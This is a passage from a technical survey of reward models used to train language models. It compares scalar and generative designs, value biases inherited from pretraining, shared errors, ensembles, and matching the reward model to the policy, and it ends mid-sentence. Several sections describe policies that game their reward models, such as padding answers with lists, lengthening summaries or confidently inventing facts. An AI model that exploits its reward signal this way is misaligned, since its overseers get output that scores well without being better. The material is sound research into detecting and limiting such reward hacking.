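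A reward model can also work without a "Yes" token by writing a critique through the unembedding and then scoring the response and critique together with an ordinary reward head, as the CLoud reward models do. Other models write both the critique and the score as text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classifies DeepSeek-GRM as a generative reward model, which it defines as one that provides written critiques in addition to a value.

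### Reasoning and the output layer as separate causes

Studies that compare "scalar" with "generative" reward models often change both the output layer and the amount of reasoning, and they disagree about which type ranks better. *GRAM* (2025) reports that scalar models do better on test data similar to the training data, while generative models do better on unfamiliar data. The "Yes"-token results above are consistent with this on familiar chat, but only partly on unfamiliar data. *RRC* (2026) finds that generative models rank much better than scalar models after training on the same preference data.

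The form of the question may explain some of the disagreement. *RRC* notes that developers typically train generative models to compare responses, whereas a reward head must score each one alone. Seeing both responses is an advantage in itself, as it was for Pan's small encoders, and generative models lose it when reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each response. In *RRC*'s experiments, their lead in ranking shrank to a marginal gain when the probability of the preferred answer was used as the reward. The paper proposes constructing rewards from rankings instead.

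*SHE* (2025) found a similarly small difference between scalar and generative reward models when training a model to judge whether products match a shopper's search. On a test of about 13,000 samples, adding a scalar reward model raised the score from 77.04 to 77.31, and a generative one raised it to 77.66. The 0.35-point gap between them could be chance on a test of this size.

To isolate reasoning, the output layer has to stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does this with generative judges of 4 billion parameters, which either answer at once or think first. The researchers trained policies of the same size against each judge and tracked their quality with an Elo-style rating from a separate "gold" evaluation:

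| Judge | Highest rating of the policy |
|---|---|
| Answers at once, without special training | 476 |
| Answers at once, trained as a judge | 961 |
| Thinks first, trained as a judge | 803 |

Among judges without special training, the one that thinks before answering produced the better policy. Among trained judges, the one that answers at once produced the better policy by 158 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 71% of comparisons. The policy trained against the trained judge that thinks first also got worse as training continued, falling from 803 to 501 by step 460. This was below the 542 of a policy trained against a judge that thinks first but had no special training. The same study found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test does not necessarily produce the best policy.

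This is one result at one model size, and better training for the thinking judge might reverse it. But it is evidence against the assumption that a reward model that reasons always trains a better policy. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how well a verifier chooses one solution from a fixed pool, where the policy doesn't adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Written reasoning can improve that choice and still give a policy more to exploit during training.

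The output layer's contribution appears small by comparison. Without reasoning, scoring with the "Yes" token and scoring with a reward head gave results within a few points of each other on most of Razin and colleagues' tests. The clearest evidence for keeping the output layer comes from Pan's model, where the encoder's word-prediction layer worked better than a new head, but that model again saw both responses at once.

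### The cost of a score

The designs differ far more in cost than in average accuracy. As an illustration, take a prompt and response of 500 tokens together, a 10-token question, and critiques of 300 tokens:

| Source of the reward | What the computer has to do | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Read the text once | 500 |
| "Yes" token | Read the text and question once | 510 |
| Implicit reward | Read the text with two models | 1,000 |
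| One critique, then "Yes" | Read the text, write the critique, read the question | 810 |
| Average over 32 critiques | Read the text once, then write 32 critiques | about 10,400 |

The second model in the implicit reward, the reference, may require no extra computation during reinforcement learning. The penalty for moving away from the starting model already requires that model's probabilities, so the program can reuse them if the starting model is also the reference.

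Critiques add more delay than token counts suggest, because a language model can read 500 tokens in parallel but has to write 300 one after another. *RLBFF* reports that its reasoning reward model takes roughly 100 times as much time and compute as the version that reads a single "Yes" or "No". The team therefore used the fast version to compare training datasets and trained the reasoning version only on the best one.

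No published comparison seems to match scalar and generative reward models on compute as well as data. A fair one would give the scalar model as much compute as the generative one, for example by using a larger backbone or averaging several reward models. With the compute needed for the 32 critiques in the table, a developer could run about 20 scalar reward models of the same size.

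## Value leanings and shared errors carried over from pretraining

A backbone learns from far more text in pretraining than in preference training, so its hidden states can carry preferences that no labeler expressed. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may therefore rank responses differently because they were built from different language models. Reward models built from the same language model tend to make the same mistakes.

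### Favourite words of Llama and Gemma reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models by the single words they score highest. They built on exhaustive token search, which five of them had introduced in 2025. This method scores every token in the vocabulary as the complete answer to a question, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

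In the 2025 work, reward models scored possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of underlying language model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

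The 2026 study measures this difference with a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). Scoring each word takes a separate pass through the network, so for this test the team used 263 dictionary words instead of the whole vocabulary. The team used 54 prompts with slightly different wordings, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst.

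On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each family scores certain words highly regardless of the prompt.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The two families therefore overlap a good deal. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Llama-based reward models also leaned toward agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words, while those of Gemma-based models included no agency words and 5 communion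 words.

Results were less consistent with a second dictionary, which has 2,040 words for five moral concerns. On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative prompts, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the words themselves more than any ranking of values.

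The ten reward models are also a small and uneven sample. Six are built on Llama and four on Gemma, and all ten come from just five developers. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion. Size and training method could therefore explain part of the difference between the families.

### The same difference in the language models

To find where the difference comes from, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to one-word answers, using 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. The base versions did too, so the difference exists before any training on instructions or preferences. The comparison does not show which part of pretraining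 causes it, because the two families differ in data, architecture and vocabulary.

The team also searched the whole shared vocabulary with a variant of the implicit reward. This variant compares Llama with Gemma, rather than a trained model with its starting version, so the log-ratio is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through training.

A plain log-ratio gives absurd results for rare tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama. Its log-ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever produce it. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

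$$s = \frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The rare token's score falls to almost zero. An answer with a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.4 under Llama scores 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. As a check, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score then ranked those ten words highest.

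For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came first among 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" came second to last, just above a marker for bold text. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, perhaps partly because larger models put more probability on a single answer, which raises the score even when their ranking of answers stays the same.

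It is less clear how the leaning gets from these probabilities into the reward, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The conversion discards the unembedding that produces the probabilities, so the leaning must pass through the hidden states. The hidden state after a response may encode how well the response fits the prompt, by the standards the language model learned in pretraining. If so, and if labelers usually prefer responses that fit well, the head would learn to reward this feature, which would bring those standards into the reward.

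### How preference training changes the gap

The team could not separate the effect of the language model from that of the training in the published reward models, so it trained its own. It started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. Each run made two passes over the comparisons with LoRA and the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The team saved the weights every 1,000 updates and scored the full vocabulary each time.

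When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between them was widest at the first saved checkpoint. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training and then stayed roughly constant. Each update used 16 comparisons, so one pass through the data took about 4,800 updates. The gap therefore stopped narrowing while the models were still training on new comparisons.

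The scores of individual words changed in ways consistent with the two models growing more alike. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. Most of this change happened early. By update 4,000, the Llama-based model already ranked about seven in eight pairs of tokens in their final order.

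The team trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The gap between the finished models was smaller when they were trained on more comparisons. The team estimates that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, about fourteen times as many as HelpSteer2 contains.

This estimate is rough. Every run made two passes, so a run with more comparisons also had more updates, and either could have narrowed the gap. The team also fixed the random seeds, so the results don't show how much the gap varies from run to run.

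The estimate doesn't apply to every language model either. Reward models made from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based ones. Training on the Skywork comparisons did not narrow their gap with the Llama-based model, and the gap remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

A gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based GRMs, even though these had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. GRM trains the backbone to keep predicting text, so it may preserve the language model's leanings along with its useful features. That would be a drawback, but the evidence is indirect because the GRMs learned from a different mixture of data than the team's own reward models, and the team had no ordinary reward models trained on the same 630,000 comparisons.

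One-word answers are an odd test for a reward model trained on full responses, and some of the highest-scoring tokens look accidental. After training on the Skywork comparisons, the Llama-based model's top token was "groot", which is Dutch for "great". The Qwen-based model's was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", which software licences print in capitals. The dictionary results depend less on such oddities because they use the median rank of many words. In the 2025 work, a search for high-scoring answers a few tokens long, including lengths of two and nine, found the same general pattern, but nobody has shown that it holds for paragraphs.

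Christian and colleagues used only small language models in the controlled runs and did not train any policies against the resulting reward models, though they expect the leanings to reach the policy. They cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed value trade-offs in language models through RLHF and also found that differences between base models shrank but did not disappear. However, a policy also has leanings from its own pretraining, so that result doesn't show how much the reward model contributes.

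No labeler could settle whether freedom is greater than love, and a typical set of comparisons contains little evidence about it, so the backbone's leaning can determine the reward model's answer.

### Errors shared within one pretraining run

Reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well can still give different scores in cases those comparisons don't settle. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this underspecification and measures how much of it depends on pretraining.

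They used T5, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. They pretrained it from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. From each pretrained model, they trained five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

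On familiar comparisons, the 25 were almost interchangeable. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when one reward model picked the best of many sampled responses and the others scored its choice. The table gives the results at 3 billion parameters:

| | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful chat, best of 32 |
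|---|---|---|
| Average reward before selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Reward of the choice, from the model that picked it | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| From others with the same pretraining seed | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| From others with a different pretraining seed | 2.35 | 1.96 |
| Same choice by two models with the same pretraining seed | 43% | 47% |
| Same choice by two models with different pretraining seeds | 26% | 35% |

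Selection raised the average summary's reward by 2.21 points, as scored by the reward model used for selection. The improvement was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by those with a different seed. Some of the apparent improvement is therefore an error that reward models from the same pretraining run share, so a developer who checks a policy with a second reward model built from the same language model may underestimate reward hacking.

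If different pretraining runs lead to different errors, combining reward models from several runs should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores in several ways, including the mean, median and minimum. The median and minimum make sense only if all members have the same zero point, so the team proposed the centring term that TRL now offers.

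The next table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model was the judge, and the ensembles used the mean score:

| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
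| Helpful chat, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpful chat, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

An ensemble of five reward models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) was compared with a single model of 3 billion. The ensemble matched the large model on summaries and beat it on chat when its members were pretrained with different seeds. When they all shared one pretraining seed, it scored about 4 points lower than the large model on summaries and level with it on chat. But using different seeds requires five pretraining runs, which few developers can afford at modern model sizes.

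The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen these comparisons. PaLM 2 also preferred the summaries chosen by the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. On chat, its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, although both beat single reward models.

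Reinforcement learning gave a similar but less consistent result. With 770-million-parameter reward models and a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the judge's average score for summaries was 1.43 with a single reward model, 1.56 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the two ensembles scored almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.37, while a single model scored 1.73.

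Even ensembles across pretraining seeds did not end reward hacking. About 8% of answers in the chat data contained a list, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the policy put one in roughly half of its answers. Its Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for error. The ensemble couldn't correct these behaviors because all its members rewarded them.

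Some of these errors probably come from the comparison data. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and every reward model applied this small preference to summaries far longer than those in its training data. Changing the pretraining seed cannot remove this kind of error. The errors involving lists are harder to explain, since preferred and rejected answers contained lists about equally often. All five pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same web corpus, so they may have learned some of the same misleading features.

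An ensemble of reward models built from Llama, Gemma and Qwen would presumably be more varied than one built from five runs of T5. The results on agency and communion suggest that the members of the mixed ensemble would at least disagree about some values. Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Christian and colleagues tested such an ensemble.

### Several heads on one backbone

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that shared pretraining makes ensembles too uniform. They hoped that disagreement within an ensemble would show which comparisons its reward models were likely to get wrong, so that labelers could concentrate on those. They built each reward model from a complete copy of the same language model, gave it its own randomly initialized head, and trained all its weights on a random half of the comparisons.

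To measure the errors exactly, the researchers generated labels with another reward model and treated its predictions as the truth. Disagreement among ensemble members had a rank correlation with error of about 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42, so it explained no more than 13% of the variance in error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label also worked no better than choosing them at random.

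Christiano and colleagues, who trained small networks from scratch, had found a similar method helpful in about three-quarters of their robot and game tasks. Gleave and Irving thought the shared language model might explain the difference, but they didn't test this by training ensembles from several language models. The later T5 experiments used such ensembles, and the results support their suspicion.

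A multi-head ensemble shares even more, because all its heads read the same hidden state. Let h_a and h_b be the hidden states of two responses, and w_i and w_j the weights of two heads. The heads disagree about the gap between the two rewards by

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot (h_a - h_b)$$

If one answer cites a real paper, another cites an invented one, and the backbone gives both the same hidden state, every head will score them equally, because each head computes its score from the hidden state alone. Adding more heads or combining their scores differently cannot reveal the error.

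On a frozen backbone, the heads may agree even where the hidden states differ. A quadratic penalty on the weights gives the loss a single minimum, so heads that reach it on the same comparisons are identical. Without the penalty, training moves each head only along the differences between chosen and rejected hidden states. The heads keep their random starting values in all other directions, so they continue to disagree there.

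This kind of disagreement between heads indicates that a response's hidden state is unlike anything in the comparisons. The disagreement shrinks as comparisons are added, because a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has only 2,048 independent directions and a dataset of ordinary size can cover them all. Training each head on a different part of the data would preserve some disagreement.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads together with their backbone, Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They ran PPO for 15 passes to provoke overoptimisation and judged the policies with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model.

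With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed reward model largely prevented the fall and did about as well as an ensemble of three complete reward models. Its two extra heads add a few thousand weights, compared with about 2.6 billion for two extra reward models.

The three complete reward models all came from a single language model, so they lacked the variety that different pretraining seeds provide. That may be why separate heads matched them, so the match does not show that separate heads provide all the variety an ensemble needs. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their heads with an ensemble across pretraining seeds. They also describe Gleave and Irving's ensemble, which gave disappointing results, as several heads on one backbone. Its members were in fact separate networks, so it had more room for variety than theirs.

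Disagreement between heads can still make policy training safer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses the variance among its ten reward heads' scores to scale the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the policy changes less where the heads disagree. The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, then scored them with a larger reward model based on Llama. Average quality was about the same in both groups, but 5% of the variance-aware policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the others.

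The same rule could make a shared error worse. Under it, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by

$$e^{\,r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$$

and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the average reward, σ² the variance between heads and β a constant. With a reward of 1 and β at 1, the factor is 2.7 when the variance is 1, but 55 when the variance is 0.25. If the common backbone makes every head overrate a response, the variance is low and the policy moves towards that response more strongly. The method protects against errors that the heads disagree about and can amplify errors that they share.

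### Differences between pretraining runs with similar loss

Five pretraining seeds are too few to show how widely results can vary. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in starting weights and data order. Their main experiment uses a synthetic task with no reward models or human preferences, so it applies to reward modelling only by analogy.

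The networks learned from short strings giving facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing the cities' coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught them a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from both regions.

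The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. Accuracy on familiar examples (median 89%) was also a poor predictor, since networks that failed the mixed test often did as well on familiar examples as those that passed. When seven of the networks were each fine-tuned with fourteen data orders, the results varied much less than they did between pretraining seeds, except in borderline cases.

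Yang and Park traced the difference to the hidden states. When they trained two poor networks to reproduce the hidden states of a good one, accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28% and 27%. It stayed at about 7% when they trained the poor networks to reproduce the good network's outputs instead. Two networks can therefore predict text almost equally well but differ greatly as starting points for fine-tuning.

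The researchers also fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on changes to their hidden states. Networks with good hidden states still learned the task and generalised, but those with poor hidden states could no longer fit even the familiar examples well. Protecting a reward model's pretrained features may likewise help only if those features suit the judgments it has to make.

A smaller experiment used real language models from the Pythia family, whose developers released ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of several sizes. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people and places, the models answered questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten runs at 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

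Researchers could also test reward models directly by training them from all ten of these Pythia runs on the same comparisons, with several fine-tuning seeds per run, and measuring how much their out-of-distribution accuracy varies. The experiment would take little compute at these model sizes. It isn't possible with a current model such as Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta has released the weights from only one pretraining run.

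## Matching the reward model and the policy

Developers built early reward models for text from the same language model as the policy. Today, a developer can just as easily download a high-scoring reward model built from another company's checkpoint. Such a reward model may rank test pairs better and still train a worse policy.

### The argument from shared knowledge

Touvron and colleagues gave the usual argument for matching in Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023). They started their reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward models would have the chat model's knowledge. They argued that a reward model with less knowledge than the policy could favour hallucinations, or false statements that the policy makes up.

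Suppose someone asks when a small museum opened, and the policy's weights contain the right year but the reward model's don't. The reward model can't distinguish the right year from an invented one, so its score depends on other qualities, such as how sure and detailed the answer sounds. A confident wrong date then scores as high as the right one, and higher than an answer that admits doubt. Reinforcement learning would push the policy towards inventing dates even when it could have answered correctly.

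Touvron and colleagues did not test this argument. One could test it by training one reward model from the policy's own family and another from a less knowledgeable model, using the same comparisons for both, and counting the false statements each resulting policy makes. The InstructGPT work offers some evidence against a strong version of the argument, since its largest policy did well with a much smaller reward model. But OpenAI's preliminary experiments measured overall quality, so they could have missed a rise in confident errors.

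### Seventeen reward models for one policy

The most direct evidence on matching comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of their own reward models. The policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. For comparison, the Tulu 3 checkpoint after DPO, which was trained on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

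They also tested the reward models with best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Reward model starts from | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu after SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
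| Tulu after SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu after SFT, overtrained | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu after SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The most accurate reward model produced the worst policy in the table, which gained only 0.4 points over its starting score. The overtrained reward model (three epochs at a high learning rate) scored 23 points lower on RewardBench 2 but produced a policy that was 5.7 points better.

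With the training data and settings held fixed, switching the reward model's starting checkpoint from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the policy's score by 3 to 6 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because retraining some reward models with the same listed settings changed the resulting policy's score by 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in another. The reward model and the policy don't have to match exactly. Reward models made from Tulu's final checkpoint, which had gone through two more training stages than the policy, produced policies that scored 59.8 and 59.9.

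Among the nine Tulu-based reward models trained on correctly labeled Tulu comparisons, accuracy hardly affected the policies' scores. The reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Accuracy mattered only when it was very low. Malik and colleagues deliberately made three poor reward models by training on reversed preferences. These scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

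Benchmark scores are a better guide when the reward model only chooses among finished responses, as in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 scores was 0.87. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to pick a reward model for this use by its benchmark score, but for PPO to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own checkpoint.

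### Why the Llama-based reward models did worse

Malik and colleagues attribute the fall to a difference in lineage, but Tulu 3 and Llama 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. They tested no reward model from another pretrained family, because they used only reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy. This mismatch is therefore narrower than one between, say, a Gemma reward model and a Llama policy, and it is surprising that it did so much harm.

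The common ancestor also makes missing knowledge an unlikely cause. When trained on both datasets, the two kinds of reward model score within about two points of each other on RewardBench 2's factuality questions.

Perhaps the Llama-based reward models were less suited to Tulu's writing style. Malik and colleagues found a slight bias of this kind when they had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's responses higher than the others did, even when trained on the same preference data.

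But a reward model that favours one model's style over another's may still judge accurately among responses that are all in one style. The best-of-16 test used responses from the starting policy, and the Llama-based reward models chose among them better than any other reward model in the experiment. Unfamiliar style could still have caused problems later, once PPO had changed the policy's responses. For instance, a Llama-based reward model might have given higher rewards to responses that sounded more like Llama, even if the answers were no more correct.

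Familiarity with the prompts may also matter. PPO used prompts from the Tulu comparisons, so reward models trained on those comparisons had already seen them. This could explain why the overtrained reward model worked well in PPO but badly on new questions. It could also explain part of the drop in performance with Skywork data alone, where the Tulu-based reward models produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. It cannot explain the results for the Llama-based reward models, which had all trained on the Tulu comparisons too.

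Tuning is harder to rule out, because the right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings, and the gap remained when they repeated the Llama-based runs with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325. But that change shifts the trade-off between reward and penalty only as much as multiplying the rewards by about 1.5, so it would not correct a larger difference in scale.

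### Reward variance and a flat objective

An accurate reward model can also fail by separating the policy's responses too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the reward over responses that the policy would write to a given prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big]$$

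Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn from the policy, so unlike ranking accuracy, it depends on how far apart the rewards are.

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the score of response y is then

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x, y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

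where r̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. If every response the policy is likely to write earns nearly the average, every gradient is close to zero. Take one reward model and two policies:

| | Reward | Probability under policy A | Probability under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −1.00 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| Right but clumsy answer | 0.48 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Right and clear answer | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

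The reward model ranks all three answers correctly. For policy A, the average reward is 0.49 and the variance is 0.0001, so the gradient that favours the clear answer is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. For policy B, the average is −0.25, the variance is 0.56 and the gradient is 0.375, so policy B initially learns 75 times as fast from the same reward model.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows the training of language models in general, where responses share weights. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and true quality. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly during training, because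 the higher derivatives are small too. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Two further theorems use the simple policy with one score per response. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly, provided that model gives one good response a much higher reward than all others. The second constructs two reward models and two groups of policies such that each reward model works quickly for a different group and arbitrarily slowly for the other. Each reward model rewards a single good response, so a policy that almost never writes that response gets the same reward for the responses it does write. The theorems prove that such cases exist but don't establish how common they are.

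To see how much this matters in practice, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the standard of true quality and trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They built five reward models from the policy's own starting checkpoint. These differed in their training pairs, some of which came from the policy and the rest from other models' responses in UltraFeedback. They added an artificial reward model that kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between rewards. All rewards were on a common scale, so a higher variance meant better separation and not just larger numbers. The table leaves out two of the five:

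| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The reward model that ranked perfectly but left small gaps between its scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, a policy could gain more true quality from one of the imperfect reward models than from ArmoRM, which was used to measure true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

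These correlations are rough because there are so few reward models, and the artificial one makes accuracy look worse than it would among ordinary reward models. The advantage of high variance was also limited to short training. With more passes, true quality under the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

All five ordinary reward models started from the same checkpoint as the policy, so their variance differed only because of the comparisons they were trained on. Training on the policy's own responses doubled the variance. A developer using an outside reward model may therefore be able to improve its match with the policy by training it further on labelled responses from the policy.

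A second experiment paired four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The least accurate of the four, made from Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but true quality did not.

Reward variance might explain Malik and colleagues' puzzle. Best-of-16 sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so a reward model that ranks Tulu's responses correctly but by tiny margins would do well in that test and badly in PPO. The weakest Llama-based run ended almost where it started, as it would with a flat objective. But a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model could also finish with a low benchmark score. The reward curves would show which happened, because the reward climbs steeply under exploitation but hardly moves under a flat objective.

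Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported a similar problem in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. Their reward model reached nearly its full accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO worked poorly with the step-200 version. They concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. Low reward variance is one possible reason, because further training on the Bradley-Terry loss tends to widen the gaps between rewards after the ranking has settled, but they did not measure the variance.

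### Shared blind spots and the size of the reward model

The matching that Touvron and colleagues argue for prevents the reward model from lacking information the policy has, but it also prevents the reward model from having extra information that could correct the policy's mistakes. If the policy's weights contain a wrong date, a reward model copied from the same checkpoint probably contains it too, and will score the wrong answer as right.

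Eisenstein and colleagues showed with T5 that reward models from one pretraining run share some of their errors, and a policy from the same run plausibly has related ones. Malik and colleagues' results support this, since they found that a matched reward model starts with a slight bias towards the policy's typical outputs. Their PPO scores can't show how serious the problem is, because an average over nine benchmarks would fall if the policy lost skill but doesn't separate the errors it shares with the reward model from its other errors.

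In tests on 8-billion-parameter models, matching improved results by several points, but nobody has measured how much harm shared errors do in the same models. A reasonable compromise is to train against a matched reward model and check the policy with one from a different pretrained family. Different families usually split text into different tokens, which complicates the code but doesn't prevent mixing them. Razin and colleagues, for example, trained Pythia and Llama policies against Gemma reward models.

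The early work on overoptimisation varied the reward model's size instead of its origin. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then optimised policies against them. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_d \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

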